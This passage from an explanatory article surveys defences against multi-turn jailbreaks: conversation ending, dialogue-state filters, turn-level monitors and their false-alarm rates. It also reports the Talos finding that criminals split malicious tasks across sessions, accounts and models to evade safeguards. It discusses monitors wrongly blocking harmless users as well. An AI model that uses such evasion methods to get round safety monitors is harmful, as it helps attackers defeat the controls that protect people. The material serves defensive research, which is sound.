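Ending a conversation can stop some attacks. CYGNET's chat interface closes a conversation when it detects harmful content, but the API used in the MHJ study let testers continue. Continuing raised their success rate from 70.4 to 77.5 percent. The gain was modest, presumably because they had already succeeded on most requests without continuing.

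Another approach is to predict where the conversation is heading. Hu, Robey and Liu (2026), in *Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness Against Multi-Turn Jailbreaking Attacks*, represent the dialogue as a state that changes with each turn. Their filter, NBF, blocks a message if it would probably move the dialogue into a harmful state. They report that NBF protects models better than safety training and small classifiers do, and that it balances safety and helpfulness better.

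The results in Miah and colleagues' test were much less even. NBF reduced ICON's success rate from 86.7 to 7.5 percent and ActorAttack's from 45.0 to 7.5 percent, but X-Teaming's only from 90.8 to 85.8 percent. Tracking the dialogue seems to work well against some kinds of escalation and hardly at all against others.

The monitor in *One Turn Too Late* (Shen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) looks for the earliest turn at which the assistant's next reply, combined with all its earlier ones, would give the user enough to do harm. In the restaurant example, it would ideally stop the assistant from naming the last important ingredient, even if that ingredient was harmless alone.

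#### False alarms in ordinary conversations

Monitors need testing on harmless conversations as well as harmless prompts, because each turn in a long chat is another chance for a false alarm. *Peak + Accumulation* (2026) describes a low-compute monitor that matches suspicious phrases and adds up the evidence over turns. It caught 534 of 588 attack conversations (90.8 percent) and wrongly flagged 121 of 10,066 harmless ones (1.2 percent). Many of the false alarms were role-play, fiction or ordinary discussions of what AI can do.

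In that test, 82 percent of the flagged conversations were real attacks, but attacks made up more than 5 percent of the collection. If only one conversation in 1,000 were an attack, then among 100,000 conversations the monitor would catch about 91 of the 100 attacks and flag about 1,200 harmless conversations. Only 7 percent of its alarms would be correct. The developer might use it to select conversations for a closer check, but ending every flagged conversation would mostly affect harmless users.

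A threshold set on one collection can also fail badly on another. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) tested monitors on about 1,000 harmless multi-turn chats. One monitor's false-alarm rate ranged from zero to 20 percent, depending on the version. An earlier monitor, whose threshold was set on the CoSafe attack collection, flagged all 120 harmless chats in its sample. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) therefore calibrates its detector on realistic traffic instead of clean artificial prompts.

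A wrongful refusal does less harm if the user can easily correct it. Zheng and colleagues' simulated harmless users can test whether such corrections work, with 1,866 possible sequences of follow-ups for each opening request. A defence that allows an answer after a clear explanation is less of a nuisance than one that keeps blocking the request, but attackers can exploit the same flexibility. XSTest and PHTest can't measure this trade-off because they use single prompts.

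### Harmful work split across sessions

All these defences read at most one conversation. In August 2026, Cisco's threat-research group Talos reported that criminals were splitting malicious work across separate sessions and files so that no single request looked harmful. Talos had recovered prompt logs from attackers' computers running AI coding assistants. *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the pattern appeared across several models and platforms, and that Talos concluded the safeguards "did not provide much protection".

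The logs don't include a success rate, and they may over-represent people who kept going because the tools were working. They do show that attackers use a method that a single-conversation test can't detect. Even a perfect monitor of individual conversations would miss a harmful project if each session contained only an innocent-looking part of it.

A provider could link sessions from the same account, but it would have to keep and analyse more of its harmless users' conversations and would risk more false alarms. Attackers could also spread the work over several accounts, or over several providers so that none would see all of it. Talos found that some attackers already switched models when one refused.
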